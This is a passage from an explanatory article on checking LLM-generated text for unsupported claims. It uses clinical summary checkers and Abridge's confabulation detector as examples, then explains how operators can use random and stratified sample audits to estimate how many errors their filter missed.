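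When the checker retrieved 5 facts per claim instead of 50, its agreement with the majority fell from 88.8 to 70.9 per cent, probably because it often missed the fact that supported a claim. It also did worse on the doctors' own summaries, which contained information missing from the records. Even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as one label, agreement on claims was 79.2 per cent for the doctors' summaries and 89.3 per cent for the machine-written ones. A hospital would therefore do better to check a draft before a doctor adds to it. The checker cannot detect omissions, and it treats old mistakes in the records as true. Chung and colleagues have released their labelled statements as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so other developers can test checkers on the same data.

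Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, filters text in daily use. In one example from its *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, published in August 2025, a patient mentions taking Prozac and then corrects this to Lexapro, but the draft lists Prozac. A detector trained on more than 50,000 examples flags the claim with an explanation. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. Dismissing flags could prevent some of the damage seen in the cardiology study, where the rewriter sometimes changed correct claims that the checker had flagged, but it could also leave a real error in the draft. The doctor reviews every note before it enters the patient's record.

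Abridge reports that its detector caught 97 per cent of unsupported claims, compared with 82 per cent for GPT-4o. The company ran the test itself on an internal dataset that included real claims altered to make them unsupported. Such planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. More importantly, Abridge gives no false-alarm rate. It also does not report how often the correction step introduced an error or how many errors remained in the notes doctors received.

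The doctors' edits are an incomplete record of those remaining errors, because a doctor may overlook a mistake and sign the note without changes. Chung and colleagues believe that clinicians cannot guarantee accuracy through vigilance alone, because the errors are subtle and the records are long.

### Finding the errors that a filter missed

Many operators keep a log of what their filter rejects. They can review it to find out how many rejections were false, but not how many errors the filter accepted. Suppose a filter rejects 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers find that 600 of those rejected were wrong and 400 were correct. The filter has caught about 95 per cent of all errors if the other 9,000 answers contain 30 errors, but only half if they contain 600, and the log would be the same in both cases.

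User complaints do not reveal all the errors a filter misses. Jia and colleagues point out that an inaccurate answer can sound natural and legitimate, so a courier may not realise it is wrong.

The simplest way to estimate the missing number is to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 9,000 and find 6 errors, or 2 per cent. This implies about 180 errors among all accepted answers, so the filter has caught about 600 of 780, or 77 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, so the share caught could be anywhere from 61 to 90 per cent. Even this small audit rules out both of the cases above. Combined with the log, the audit also gives the true-acceptance rate, which is about 96 per cent in this example.

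Showing that errors are very rare takes many more checks. If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. They would therefore need to check 300 answers without finding an error to show a rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. In Chung and colleagues' study, the clinicians' initial labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one person would need 12 hours to check 300 statements and 120 hours to check 3,000.

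Reviewers can save time by checking a larger share of the answers that are likely to be wrong, as long as they correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 accepted answers scored just above the threshold, and reviewers check 150 of these and 150 of the other 8,000. They find 9 errors in the first group and 1 in the second, which implies about 60 errors among the 1,000 and 53 among the 8,000, or 1.3 per cent overall. Treating all 300 as one random sample would give 3.3 per cent. The cardiology study made a similar adjustment when it estimated the error rate among accepted claims.

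An audit also has to cover text that never reached the main checker. In the systems described above, this includes answers to requests that HaluGate classifies as "non-factual", sentences that Google's service skips, and DoorDash answers that pass on similarity alone. An operator who samples only answers that the main checker has scored will leave any errors in this text out of the estimate.

The reviewers' judgements need to be independent of the filter's. A language model used as a reviewer is likely to miss some of the same errors as the checker if both come from the same family, and people who know that an answer has passed may read it less carefully. In medicine, a single reviewer's verdict is also weak evidence, because clinicians often disagree about whether a statement is unsupported. DoorDash has people review random samples of conversations and compares their findings with those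 of its automated judge. Jia and colleagues do not publish the error rate from these reviews, which would be much better evidence than the 90 per cent reduction they report.
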